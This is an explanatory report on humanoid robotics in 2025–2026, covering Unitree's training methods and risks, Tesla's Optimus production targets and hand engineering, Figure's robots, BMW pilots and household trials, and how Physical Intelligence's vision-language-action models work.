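The robots learn such movements mainly by reinforcement learning in simulation, the method Boston Dynamics used to teach Atlas to lift a fridge. Engineers first build a virtual copy of the robot, with the weight of every part and the strength of every motor, and check it against measurements of the real machine. Many virtual robots then practise at once, and their falls damage no hardware. For a dance, the training program might score each one on how closely it follows the steps and whether it stays upright. Varying the simulated conditions at random keeps the controller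 from relying on small errors in the simulation, such as a floor with slightly too much grip.

Simulation suits running better than handling objects, partly because feet touch simpler things than hands do and need less precision. A running robot can also make up for a misplaced foot on the next step. Another reason is that a simulation of running mostly has to model the robot itself, which the maker designed and can measure. Unitree builds its own motors, so it should know their behaviour especially well.

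The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing show how fast this kind of skill has improved. At the first games, in August 2025, the best time for 100 metres was over 20 seconds. In 2026 it was 8.86 seconds, well below Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. The average speed of the best run more than doubled in a year, from under 5 metres a second to 11.3.

Unitree's H1 improved in a similar way. Its running speed rose from 3.3 metres a second in 2024 to just over 5 in 2025, when it won the 400 and 1,500 metres at the games, and to 10 in 2026. The H1 dates from 2023, so better software probably explains much of the gain, though Unitree may also have changed the hardware without renaming the robot.

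These results show that the motors are powerful and the joints are durable. They are much weaker evidence that the robots can do useful work. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the difficulty the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot that has practised a routine in simulation performs it without seeing its surroundings, so an unexpected kerb, wall or child can make it fall. A straight running track has few such obstacles, which makes it much closer to a simulation than most real settings are.

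Unitree argues that its robots' stage skills will be useful elsewhere. It says the positioning methods that let a robot vault a table would also help it climb stairs or squeeze through a narrow space, and that the methods that control a whole troupe could coordinate robots in a warehouse. This is plausible for movement, since the gala robots had to keep track of their positions, and engineers can add random obstacles to the simulation. But the routine and the rough position of each table were set in advance. A warehouse robot has to work out for itself what is in a box and how to pick it up, and running faster does not help it do either.

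### What Unitree itself considers uncertain

Unitree's prospectus contains unusually specific warnings, though some pessimism is routine because the company had a legal duty to warn investors about risks. The company says that AI models for robots are still being developed and tested around the world, and that their reliability and ability to cope with new situations are unproven. It also lists the precision and durability of robot hands as a weakness. Nobody has yet tested the robots' batteries, onboard computers or working life in large-scale use. The company admits that people and ordinary industrial machines are still better value in many factories.

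Unitree is no more certain about demand. Apart from a few special uses, households have no pressing need for a humanoid. Unitree also warns that falling demand for rented robots could lead to price competition, which might lower its prices further without any improvement in production. Its revenue growth has already slowed, to 68% in the first quarter of 2026, after revenue more than quadrupled in 2025. Profit without one-off items fell by half in that quarter as the company spent more on research and publicity. In July the United States banned imports of Unitree's future models. 陈 (2026) noticed that Unitree had changed the first risk it lists from disappointing technology to slowing growth.

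The company also concedes that it put most of its early research money into bodies and movement and relatively little into the AI that decides what a robot should do. By the end of 2025 it had not widely deployed its own general-purpose model in its products. In early 2026 it tested one in its own factory, where robots assembled joint motors. It now plans to spend about 2 billion yuan from the share sale on such models, roughly 14 times its total research budget for 2025.

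## Tesla's Optimus and its production dates

Unitree sold thousands of humanoids from a factory with very little machinery. Tesla, by contrast, has installed most of a production line designed to make a million of its Optimus humanoids a year, but has yet to deliver one to an outside customer. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has been setting dates for the robot since 2021, leaving a long record to compare with the results.

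### Promises and results

When Tesla announced Optimus in August 2021, an actor in a robot suit danced on stage, as Gold (2026) recalls in *Elon Musk is betting Tesla's future isn't about cars at all*. Tesla showed a real prototype a year later. In October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event in California, but staff were partly controlling them remotely. Mint's *Inside Elon Musk's Optimus robot project* reported in January 2026 that remote control was common at the robots' public appearances and that Tesla still built each robot by hand.

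Sources disagree about how many robots Tesla meant to build in 2025. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* gives 10,000, while Longport gives 5,000, followed by 50,000 in 2026. Both 2025 figures came from Musk. On Tesla's January 2025 earnings call, he described roughly 10,000 as the internal plan but expected only several thousand, and in March he told employees to hope for about 5,000. Tesla reportedly abandoned the target mainly because of trouble with the robot's hand. A year after setting it, Musk said Tesla had "several hundred" robots in use, mostly for learning, according to International Business Times. That is less than a fifth of the lower target, though Tesla may have built more robots than it was using.

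| Date of promise | What Musk or Tesla promised | What happened | Delay by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Tesla showed one in September 2022 | None |
| October 2024 | A household helper, with no firm date | Staff partly controlled the robots at the event | Not yet on sale |
| Early 2025 | 5,000 to 10,000 robots in 2025 | Several hundred in use by January 2026 | Tesla dropped the target |
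| 2025 | 50,000 robots in 2026 | The production line had only just started by October | Almost certain to miss |
| October 2025 | Mass production from the end of 2026 | Early production by October 2026, at an unknown rate | Not yet due |
| January 2026 | Sale to the public by the end of 2027 | – | Not yet due |
| April 2026 | Production at Fremont, California, from late July or August | Tesla reported the start on 21 October | Up to three months |
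| By September 2026 | Limited sales to businesses by late 2026 | Musk now expects them around the end of 2027 | About a year |
| October 2026 | 20,000 robots a week in "at least a year" | – | Not yet due |
| October 2026 | A video of tasks nobody programmed in advance, within two months | No sign of it by early December | Not yet due |

Tesla has been much better at showing a prototype and starting a production line than at meeting targets for the number of robots built. A company can say production has started once a few robots come off the line, but building 5,000 requires every supplier to deliver and every part to work. Musk also has a financial reason to be optimistic, because his pay plan, worth up to about $1 trillion, depends partly on Tesla delivering a million robots within ten years.

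### A million a year on paper

Tesla's third-quarter 2026 report described the robots from the new Fremont line as its first of production quality. But 易 (2026) points out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that the report left the entry for Optimus capacity blank and gave no figures for output, orders or revenue. Supply-chain reports in September suggested that Tesla had ordered parts for about 15,000 robots in 2026 and aimed to build 2,500 a week by the end of the year. Tesla has not confirmed either figure.

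Tesla designed the Fremont line to build a million robots a year, which is roughly 20,000 a week, or one every 30 seconds around the clock. That is about half the number of cars Tesla delivers in a year. The figure is the line's capacity if every part arrives on time and every workstation runs as planned, so actual output can be lower.

Optimus has about 10,000 parts, most of them new. When Tesla started making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from companies that already made them. Optimus had no such supply chain, Musk said on the July 2026 earnings call (transcript on AllMind), so Tesla had to either persuade suppliers to set up production or make the parts itself.

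So many new parts slow a factory down because a problem with any one of them can delay a robot. If each of the 10,000 parts independently has a 99.99% chance of being in stock and free of faults when needed, the chance that all of them are is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. Almost two robots in three would have to wait for a part or go back for repair. At 99.999% per part, about 90% of robots would avoid these delays. Most parts in an established car factory reached that level years ago. At Fremont, engineers have to find the bad parts one by one, and many faults only show up once robots are coming off the line.

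Musk expects output to follow an S-curve, with a long, slow start before a steep rise. If output grew by a constant percentage each week, from 1,000 robots a week at the start of 2027 to 20,000 at the end, Tesla would make about 330,000 that year. Starting from 100 a week, it would make about 195,000. Most analysts forecast between 100,000 and 500,000. Musk has also suggested that Tesla could make a million robots in 2027, but that is inconsistent with his own estimate of when the line will reach full speed.

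### Why the hand is so difficult

Musk has called the hand and forearm "the majority of the engineering difficulty of the entire robot". Most of the muscles that bend human fingers are in the forearm and pull on tendons that cross the wrist. Teslarati's *Tesla Optimus V3 hand and arm details revealed in new patents* describes a similar layout, in which actuators in the forearm pull three thin cables for each finger. Channels inside the finger guide the cables behind some joints and in front of others, so one joint can bend without moving the others. Each finger has four independent movements and the wrist has two. If the thumb is like the other fingers, the total is 22, compared with Musk's figure of 27 or 28 for a human hand. Tesla filed the patents in October 2024, so the hand now in production may differ.

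Putting the actuators in the forearm leaves room for stronger motors and keeps the fingers slim, but it adds a lot of hardware. If each cable has its own actuator, two hands need about 30 actuators, roughly as many as the G1 described earlier has joints in its whole body. Three cables cannot control four movements separately, so at least one movement in each finger presumably depends on the others.

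The cables cause problems of their own, which some rough numbers can illustrate:

- **Force.** A finger is a lever. If the fingertip is 80 mm from the knuckle and the cable passes 8 mm from the centre of that joint, pressing with 10 newtons (about the weight of a litre of water) takes a pull of 100 newtons. A thin cable has to bear that load every time the robot grips firmly.
- **Friction.** A cable rubs wherever it bends around a guide. The motor's pull must exceed the pull at the finger by a factor of e^(μφ), where μ is the coefficient of friction and φ is the total angle of the bends in radians. With μ = 0.1 and half a turn of bends, that is 37% more. The amount changes as the hand moves and wears, so the robot can't tell exactly how hard it is pressing from the effort of its motors.
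- **The wrist.** If a cable passes 10 mm to one side of the wrist's axis, bending the wrist by 60 degrees changes the length of its path by about 10 mm. That is enough to turn an 8 mm finger joint by 75 degrees, so the hand could open or close just because the wrist moved.

Tesla's patents describe cables that run side by side in the forearm and shift to one above the other as they cross the wrist into the hand. This arrangement reduces stretching, friction and unwanted finger movement when the wrist moves. The motors can correct for the remaining effects, but only if the software has data on the wrist's position and the cables' condition.

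Touch sensors are another difficulty because they must be soft enough to deform on contact, yet survive constant use. In October 2026 Musk said it was hard to make sensors that don't break after a few thousand cycles, according to Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder*. A robot that picks up an object every 30 seconds for 20 hours a day would grip 2,400 times daily, so a sensor that lasted 3,000 cycles would fail on the second day. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key with cameras alone, so some jobs may not need touch. Cameras help less with Musk's example of a hard task, driving a small self-tapping screw into wood, because the hand must push hard while staying precisely aligned, and cameras don't measure force.

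The cables, gears and rubber in a robot hand wear out and, unlike human skin and tendons, cannot repair themselves. Playtech's *Elon Musk recunoaște că robotul Tesla Optimus are încă probleme serioase* reports that Musk sees no point in selling a robot that breaks down after a few weeks. Optimus's hand uses custom gears, which have no record of use in other products. Thicker parts would last longer but would make the fingers bulkier and less delicate.

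Progress on the hand has been hard to judge from Musk's statements. In mid-2025 he said Tesla was struggling to finish the design. By early 2026 he said it had solved the hardest problems, including human-level dexterity. In October 2026, Tesla's managers still described the hand as the most challenging part of the hardware, though most of the rest of the robot's design was stabilizing.

Some engineers think Tesla has made the job harder than it needs to be. RJ Scaringe, who runs the carmaker Rivian and chairs a company that builds factory robots, said in CNN's *Elon Musk’s robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026) that the human body evolved for reasons unrelated to manufacturing. He argues that wheels suit a factory better than legs and that copying the body's many joints is expensive. Scaringe has a rival product to promote, but the usual two-jawed gripper does have far fewer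 parts to wear out than a humanlike hand.

Tesla's best argument for a humanlike hand is that it could make the robot easier to train. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, said on the July call that a robot with human shape and dexterity can learn from watching people, including Tesla's own factory workers and videos on the internet. With a simpler hand, the software would first have to work out how to do the same job with different fingers. But a humanlike hand is harder to engineer, and Tesla will gain only if it works well enough to copy what people do.

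### Magnets and chips

Rare-earth magnets are unusually strong for their size, so electric motors that use them can be small and still powerful. This matters most in a robot's arms, where there is little space. China dominates production of these magnets and restricted exports in 2025. Musk said in October 2026 that the restrictions had delayed Optimus by two or three months and left Tesla with robots that had no arms.

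The magnets can therefore explain only a small part of the delays. But one missing component can hold up an otherwise complete robot, and a supply large enough for several hundred robots may be far too small for a million. Musk wants Tesla to be able to make every part in the United States, but for now the company also relies on China, where it has been approving suppliers of other Optimus parts.

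*特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that Tesla also plans to fit its new AI5 chip in the robot's main computer from about April 2027, with roughly ten times the computing power of the current AI4. This would allow the robot to run a larger neural network without relying on a distant data centre. Robots built before then will presumably need a new computer or have to run smaller models. Tesla and Musk's rocket company SpaceX are also building a chip factory in Texas, called Terafab, because Musk expects that a chip shortage would otherwise limit robot production.

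### Should the factory come first?

The main argument for building the factory early is that Tesla might lose years if it looked for suppliers only after the software could do useful work. Tesla cleared the old car line at Fremont in 46 days, but finding and correcting faults in thousands of new parts takes much longer, and it can do that while the software is unfinished. Tesla also gave up few sales by clearing the line, since the Model S and Model X cars built there were selling only about 30,000 a year.

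Tesla also needs robots to train the software. Its self-driving system learned from millions of customers' cars, but there is no such fleet of robots. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* describes a plan for 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks and learn from their successes and failures. Training is a good reason to build a factory, but not necessarily such a large one, because at full speed the Fremont line could make all the training robots in a week.

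Higher production should also lower the cost. Going from about 500 robots to a million would be 11 doublings of cumulative production. The cost would fall by about 55% at the 7% learning rate estimated earlier for Unitree's humanoids, and by about 87% at the 17% rate estimated for its robot dogs. These savings would also depend on finding buyers for a million robots. Musk has talked of a price of $20,000 to $30,000 at full scale, but Tesla has not published one.

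The strongest argument against building Optimus early is that the design isn't finished. Tesla is still changing parts to make the robot safer, more reliable and longer-lasting. A new finger joint may require new moulds, new tests and a new agreement with a supplier, and robots already built will have the old joint. Tesla could avoid this by freezing the design, but then it might make thousands of robots with a hand that wears out. Musk says Tesla will not freeze the design even after production starts, according to Halk TV's *Musk robot ordusu hazırlıyor*. This lets Tesla fix early mistakes in later robots, but it also means a factory must wait longer before it can simply repeat the same work.

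Idle machinery also costs money. Tesla's operating profit fell 56% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, while research spending rose 69% and capital spending rose 110%. Optimus accounts for only part of these changes, since Tesla is also spending heavily on self-driving cars and computing. On the July call, Musk defended the approach, saying that finishing sooner was worth some waste.

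Whether he is right depends mostly on how likely the software is to arrive soon. Suppose, for illustration, that the line cost $2 billion and that Tesla could earn 10% a year on the money elsewhere. An idle year would then cost $200 million. If being ready a year earlier let Tesla sell a million more robots at a profit of $5,000 each, it would be worth $5 billion. A 4% chance that the software would be ready that year would then be enough to justify building early. On these numbers, having to rebuild the line is a much bigger risk than leaving it idle. If a redesign also made half the equipment useless, the cost would rise to $1.2 billion and the required chance to 24%. Weak demand would raise the required chance further.

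Unitree relies on hiring, which avoids most of that risk but would probably be too slow if demand suddenly jumped. Tesla could have chosen a middle course by building a line for tens of thousands of robots a year, with room to expand. That would have supplied the training programme and exposed most of the faulty parts, and Tesla would have had much less equipment to replace if the hand changed.

### The December 2026 shareholder meeting

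At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he expected Tesla to be making a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. According to a bank analyst's summary in Freedom Bunker's *SpaceX Merger Not Guaranteed* (2026), he said Optimus was at least ten times harder to manufacture than to design, and he expected sales to outside customers to begin in about a year. The AI5 chip should reach volume production in the second quarter of 2027. Tesla does not appear to have said how many robots it has built.

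The first outside customers will probably be companies that want robots for dangerous or repetitive work. However, Sözcü's *Otomotiv devi fabrikalarında seri üretime geçiyor* reports that Musk also told shareholders Optimus could be working in homes in about a year. Homes would be a much harder test than factories, because every home is different and has no technician on hand when something breaks.

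The promised video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody programmed in advance is due by about 21 December. It would be the first public evidence from Tesla on whether the new robot can handle unfamiliar work. It would be convincing only if it were uncut, included the failures and ruled out remote control.

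## Figure's three robots and their software

Figure, a Californian company that Brett Adcock founded in 2022, put robots into a customer's factory before it had a high-volume production line, the opposite of Tesla's approach. It has replaced its robot and its software about once a year each, but at different times, so observers can often tell whether an improvement depended on the new hardware or the new software.

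| Date | Body | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Figure 01, a prototype with cables on the outside | – |
| August 2024 | Figure 02, with new hands, six cameras and three times the computing power | – |
| February 2025 | – | Helix controls the upper body |
| September 2025 | – | Helix learns from videos of people to find its way through cluttered rooms |
| October 2025 | Figure 03, with palm cameras, touch sensors and faster actuators | – |
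| January 2026 | – | Helix 02 controls the whole body |
| April 2026 | – | An update lets the robot see and climb stairs |
| September 2026 | – | Helix 2.5 does chores in unfamiliar homes |
| November 2026 | Figure 04 fully designed, not yet released | – |

Figure intended its first robot for manual work in warehouses, according to Wikipedia's *Figure AI*. NVIDIA's *Figure Unveils Next-Gen Conversational Humanoid Robot With 3x AI Computing* reported that the second followed about ten months later.

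### Which improvements needed a new body

The first Helix was a vision-language-action model that ran on Figure 02, a robot introduced six months earlier. It paired a slow network, which interpreted the scene and the instruction, with a fast one that adjusted the robot's movements 200 times a second. Figure's *Helix* reported that the model could handle thousands of objects that were not in its training data. Seven months later, Figure's *Project Go-Big* reported that Helix could follow spoken directions through a cluttered room after training only on videos of people, and neither advance appears to have required new hardware.

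Figure then designed its third robot around Helix. Each camera has twice the frame rate of the old ones, a quarter of the delay and a 60% wider view. A camera in each palm shows the object in the hand when a cupboard door or the hand itself blocks the view from the head. The fingertips are softer, and their sensors detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a paperclip. Like Tesla, Figure found that the touch sensors on the market could not survive real use. It developed its own and calls them extremely durable, but doesn't say how many grips they last.

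Helix 02 uses the palm cameras and touch sensors, which Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* credits with letting the robot pick out single pills and dispense exact amounts from a syringe. Figure 02 had no palm cameras, and a software update could not have added them.

Much of the rest of Helix 02 was new software. A learned controller replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code for walking and balance. It learned from more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement and from practice in simulation, according to VnExpress' *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*. In the main demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 actions over four minutes, closing a drawer with its hip and lifting the dishwasher door with its foot. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that Figure gave neither an error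 rate nor the number of attempts the video took. Figure 02 also had hips and feet, so it might have done some of these actions with the same software, but Figure does not appear to have tried.

Later gains came without changes to the robot's body. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* reported a new chore little more than a month after Helix 02 came out. In April, Figure added stair climbing. Until then, the walking controller sensed only the robot's own joints and motion, so it could not detect a step ahead and an operator had to help. The new version turns images from the head cameras into a three-dimensional picture of the ground ahead. Figure trained it on thousands of simulated terrains and says the same network climbs real stairs without further training.

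Gains in speed are harder to attribute to software or hardware alone. By May 2026 a Figure robot had reached 98.5% of human throughput in a ten-hour sorting contest, according to YesPress' *Figure* (2026), a company profile. Better software probably helped, but Figure 03's actuators can also move twice as fast as its predecessor's.

### What carries over to the next body

A trained network is fitted to particular cameras, joints and motors. Moving a camera changes where a cup appears in the image, and changing a finger alters how the hand closes on the same command. Xue and colleagues had to correct for small differences even between two robots of the same model. The change from Figure 02 to Figure 03 was much larger, since Figure 03 has cameras in its palms and no recording from Figure 02 includes that view. Demonstrations that people recorded by steering Figure 02 are therefore less useful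 for training the new robot.

Walking controllers are easier to replace, because engineers can simulate the new body and retrain. Videos of people don't depend on any robot, so a company can reuse them for each new body, though the network still has to learn how human movements correspond to the robot's.

This makes Index, Figure's dataset of human behaviour, potentially its most durable asset. Figure's *Introducing Index* says the company first tried to buy such data, but vendors could not supply enough of it at the required quality and variety, so it built an app for people to upload videos of everyday tasks. Леви's *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»* reports that in September about 86,000 people a week were contributing 35 minutes of video every second. Koetsier's *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (2026) reports 210,000 weekly uploaders and 81 minutes a second by November. That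 is about 117,000 hours a day, or an average of nearly four hours a week from each uploader.

Training for Helix 2.5 began with Index alone, whereas Helix 02 started from an existing vision-language model. Figure could in principle train the next model on the same videos and collect new robot data only for the final stage. Figure does not appear to have published a test of one trained model on two different bodies, so nobody outside the company knows how much work a new body requires.

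Figure began retiring Figure 02 after the new robot came out, and in September 2026 it melted down some of the old robots at a foundry in Finland. Figure's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) explains that maintaining the old fleet no longer made sense and that taking the robots apart would have delayed Figure 04. Engineers trained the robots in simulation to jump into the molten steel on their own, which showed that they could still learn new movements about two years after their launch.

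### Loading sheet metal at BMW

BMW first tried Figure 02 for several weeks in 2024 at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, as BMW Group announced that August. The robot picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture, where ordinary robot arms welded them. That November, BimmerLife's *Humanoid Robot Figure 02 Flexes Upgrades at BMW Plant Spartanburg* (2024) reported up to 1,000 placements a day. Figure's publicity soon overstated the work. Adcock had written of "end-to-end operations" for BMW, but a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a single robot was doing one limited task and had only recently started working during production hours.

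Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that in the longer pilot, which ended in 2025, the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 BMW X3s. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* gives the pilot's length as ten months. The robot loaded three parts per cycle, which is about one cycle for each car. With ten-hour shifts, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about 25 working weeks. The rest of the 11 months was presumably spent on setup and testing.

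The average rate follows from the same totals:

90,000 parts / 1,250 hours = 72 parts an hour = 24 cycles an hour, or one every 150 seconds

BMW's line required a cycle of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. At that pace, the robot would have loaded about 129 parts an hour, so it averaged a little over half the required rate. The line may have stopped or waited for cars, and Figure may have counted the waiting as running time, so the lower average does not prove that the robot was slow.

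These figures are not enough to compare the robot with a worker. Epoch AI assesses robots on reliability, speed relative to a person, cost and transfer. Figure published its reliability targets but not its results. It wanted the robot to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to need no human intervention during a shift. At the average rate, a shift had 240 cycles, so a 99% success rate would mean two or three failures a shift. The robot would have to correct those itself to meet the second target.

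Neither company appears to have said how many parts a person loads at the same station, or how many engineers looked after the robot. Speed may matter less here because a person who loaded faster would have to wait for the welding arms, though they could use that time to fetch parts or check quality. BMW also had to add safety barriers and partitions and improve its 5G coverage, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A fair comparison would include those costs.

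BMW Group says that movements trained in the laboratory carried over to stable shift work in the pilot faster than it had expected. The pilot also showed that the forearm was the robot's weakest part. The forearm has to fit three kinds of movement into a tight space where heat builds up. It contained a circuit board that passed signals to the wrist motors, and cables that flexed as the wrist moved. Software could not have fixed this weakness, and a short demonstration would probably not have revealed it. In Figure 03, each wrist motor's controller connects directly to the main computer, which eliminates the board and the moving cables and simplifies cooling.

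### Sorting parts with Figure 03

In June 2026 Figure returned to Spartanburg with Figure 03 and a harder job, parts sequencing, which Hyundai has also chosen as the first job for Atlas. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot picks them out, puts each one into the correct slot of a trolley and pulls the trolley. Sheet-metal loading repeats much the same movement every time, but parts in a container can shift, turn and cover one another. The robot also has to take steps while holding a part in both hands. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls this a first demonstration.

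Neither company appears to have said how many robots are taking part. According to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, one robot works for four to five hours and another can take over while it charges, so continuous work needs at least two. Figure 03 charges wirelessly through coils in its feet when it steps onto a mat. Two years after its first trial, BMW was still testing, and a spokesperson told the magazine that the aim was to validate the application and gain experience. The spokesperson gave no target for the number of robots.

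### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Helix 02 learned from data that Figure collected in the places where the robot would later work. That is practical for a warehouse but not for millions of homes. In September 2026 Figure tested whether Helix 2.5 could do without such data. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had Figure 03 do three chores in them. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules:

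| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | One minute per toy |
| Folding towels | The four corners of each towel within about an inch of one another | Three minutes per towel |
| Making a bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, with the fabric smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

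Figure fixed the scoring rules beforehand. A half-made bed counted as a failure, and so did any attempt in which a person stepped in for safety. For each chore, Figure used the same trained network in every home. The toys, towels and bedding were not in the robot's training data for the chores, and the beds and sofas belonged to the homes. According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Figure had already trained the robot on all three chores elsewhere, so the test covered new places and objects but not new tasks.

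Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points if the attempts were independent. Figure also trained a second network with the same design and chore data, but without Index. It succeeded 9% of the time (8.3% according to Леви), and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The people scoring the attempts did not know which network they were watching.

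But the second network was a weak baseline because it had no earlier training, whereas Helix 02 started from a model already trained on images and language. The experiment therefore shows that training on videos of people is much better than no earlier training, but not how much the videos add to the usual starting point. In a comparison that comes closer to measuring this, Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of a Helix 02 network on the same task with half as much task data, even though only the older network had training data from the place where Figure tested it. Figure ran and scored all these tests itself.

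Figure also trained four models on different amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest. Each doubling of the data lowered the error in predicting the robot's next movement by a predictable amount. Results from the models trained on less data were enough to forecast, to four decimal places, the error of the model trained on the most. Such forecasts help Figure decide how much data to collect, but a lower prediction error can't be converted into a known success rate at tasks such as making a bed. Success rates could level off while prediction error keeps falling.

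### What 56% means for a household

A robot that tried to make the bed every morning, with a 56% chance of success, would fail about three days a week, or 160 days a year. If each day's result were independent, it would get through a full week without failing about 2% of the time (0.56^7), or roughly one week a year. To fail only once a month, it would need a success rate of about 97%.

The failures would probably not be spread evenly across homes, though. A robot that can't handle one family's heavy duvet will fail there every morning, while another family's robot may almost always succeed. Figure averaged 14 attempts per home, so it could publish each home's results to show whether the failures are concentrated in certain homes. A buyer would care more about this than about the average success rate.

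The strict scoring also makes the robot look less useful than it may be. If tidying had the average success rate and the robot had the same independent chance of missing each of 15 toys, it would put away about 96% of them. A parent would still be glad of a floor with one toy left on it, or a folded towel with its corners slightly out of line. But a family would have to check the work every day, and an attempt that ends because someone has to step in for safety is much worse than a missed toy.

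The robot is also slow. 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) noted that it took more than five minutes to fold four towels in Figure's video, though this matters little if nobody needs the towels soon. More encouragingly, when the robot in the same video failed to grasp the last object on the floor, it changed its angle and tried again without help. Market Business News reports that Figure itself says general humanoid robotics has not been solved.

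In November Musk said that existing humanoids could not pick up an apple if someone moved the table. Adcock answered with a 41-second video of Figure 03 doing that. Dir.bg's *Figure отговори на критиките на Мъск с 41-секунден тест на хуманоиден робот* points out that the robot may have already known the action, even if the scene was new. One success is also much weaker evidence than 420 attempts with published failures. Earlier that month Adcock had called a newer model "baby AGI", but Figure does not appear to have published a comparable test of it.

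### A thousand robots

Figure builds its robots at BotQ, a factory in San Jose. The company says its first line can make up to 12,000 robots a year and that it aims to produce 100,000 in total over four years. At 12,000 a year, the line would make only 48,000 in that time, so the goal requires a second line or a much faster one. Some accounts, including YesPress, misreport the goal as 100,000 a year.

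By 29 April 2026 BotQ had built more than 350 Figure 03s and had gone from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. Figure demonstrated the hourly rate, but its average output was lower. AlgeriaTech reports that Figure announced its 1,000th Figure 03 on 23 July, which implies about 650 robots in 85 days, or fewer than eight a day. One an hour around the clock would have produced about 2,000 in that time. Over a year, eight a day would be about a quarter of the line's stated capacity.

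Growth also slowed sooner than some expected. In *This Humanoid Robot Maker Is Doubling Deliveries Every Month*, Koetsier estimated 60 robots in February, 120 in March and perhaps 240 in April, but the average from May to July was only about 230 a month. Quality may have been one limit, since just over 80% of robots passed their final tests the first time in April. Figure may also have had no reason to build faster, because many of the robots were for its own use. Figure says they go to research, data collection, housework trials and the development of commercial uses, so most may not be shipments to buyers.

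Koetsier reports that a Figure 03 costs 90% less than its predecessor, though Figure has not published the cost of either robot. A large saving is plausible because Figure now casts, moulds and stamps most parts instead of cutting them from solid metal. Some parts that used to spend over a week on a machine now take less than 20 seconds, according to Figure's *BotQ*. But the steel moulds are expensive, and each makes only one shape. Figure 04 has a new hand, which reportedly contains more actuators than an entire robot. Figure will need new moulds for any part it has changed, and new recordings of the robot using that hand.

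## Robot foundation models and progress on unchanged hardware

Figure keeps changing both its robots and its software, which makes their effects hard to separate. Physical Intelligence, the company that attempted Holson's household challenges, is an easier case. It writes software for many kinds of robot, collects much of its data with light six-jointed arms, and uses simple grippers with two parallel jaws. It has released a series of models for such hardware since October 2024, so most of their improvement must have come from software and data.

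Robot foundation models are neural networks trained on broad data and then adapted to particular robots and tasks. Physical Intelligence calls its models π0, π0.5 and so on, after the Greek letter pi.

### From words to movements

Language models could plan a robot's tasks before they could control its movements. In 2022, Google's SayCan system broke jobs such as cleaning up a spill into steps like fetching a rag, but separate software had to produce each movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. A year later, Google took a network that already handled images and language and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting model, RT-2, which Google called a vision-language-action model, directly output the gripper's position and rotation.

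RT-2 could use facts that were missing from its robot data. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a Coke can near photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move it to Taylor Swift. The robot picked the right photograph, although the robot data had nothing about Swift. Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2, later co-founded Physical Intelligence.

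But RT-2 was slow. Its largest version, with 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), ran on four chips outside the robot and gave only one to three commands a second. Physical Intelligence's π0 had 3.3 billion parameters and took 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement.

### How a vision-language-action model works

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes Physical Intelligence's April 2026 model in detail. The network takes in images from up to four cameras (one in front, one on each wrist and sometimes one behind). It also receives up to six earlier frames from each camera, the joint positions and a written instruction.

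All this goes into the backbone, a network of about 4 billion parameters that Google had already trained on pictures and text. The backbone therefore links the word "peeler" to what a peeler looks like before it processes any robot data.

A smaller network, the action expert, turns the backbone's output into movement. It produces 50 commands at a time, enough for one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 and then switches to a newly calculated sequence, so it revises its movements two or three times a second.

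The action expert generates the commands by a method called flow matching. In training, the computer takes a real sequence of actions a and mixes it with random noise ε:

x = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real actions). The network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the real actions, a − ε. When the robot is working, the network starts from fresh noise and takes five steps, each in the direction it predicts. This method is useful because people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators go around a cup on the left and half on the right, flow matching picks one side, while a network that learned the average would steer the gripper into the cup.

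The first source of training data is human demonstration. People steer the robot through a task many times, and the model learns to imitate them by predicting their actions from the camera images. But the robot also copies its operators' slowness and errors, and a small mistake of its own can put it in a position that never occurred in the demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning addresses both by training on the robot's own attempts. Physical Intelligence introduced this method in November 2025 with its π\*0.6 model. A second network learns to estimate, from any moment in an attempt, how close the robot is to success. If an action improves that estimate more than expected, the software labels it as good. The main network trains on both good and bad actions, with their labels, and the software then prompts it only for good ones. On some of the hardest tasks, successes per hour more than doubled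 and the failure rate roughly halved.

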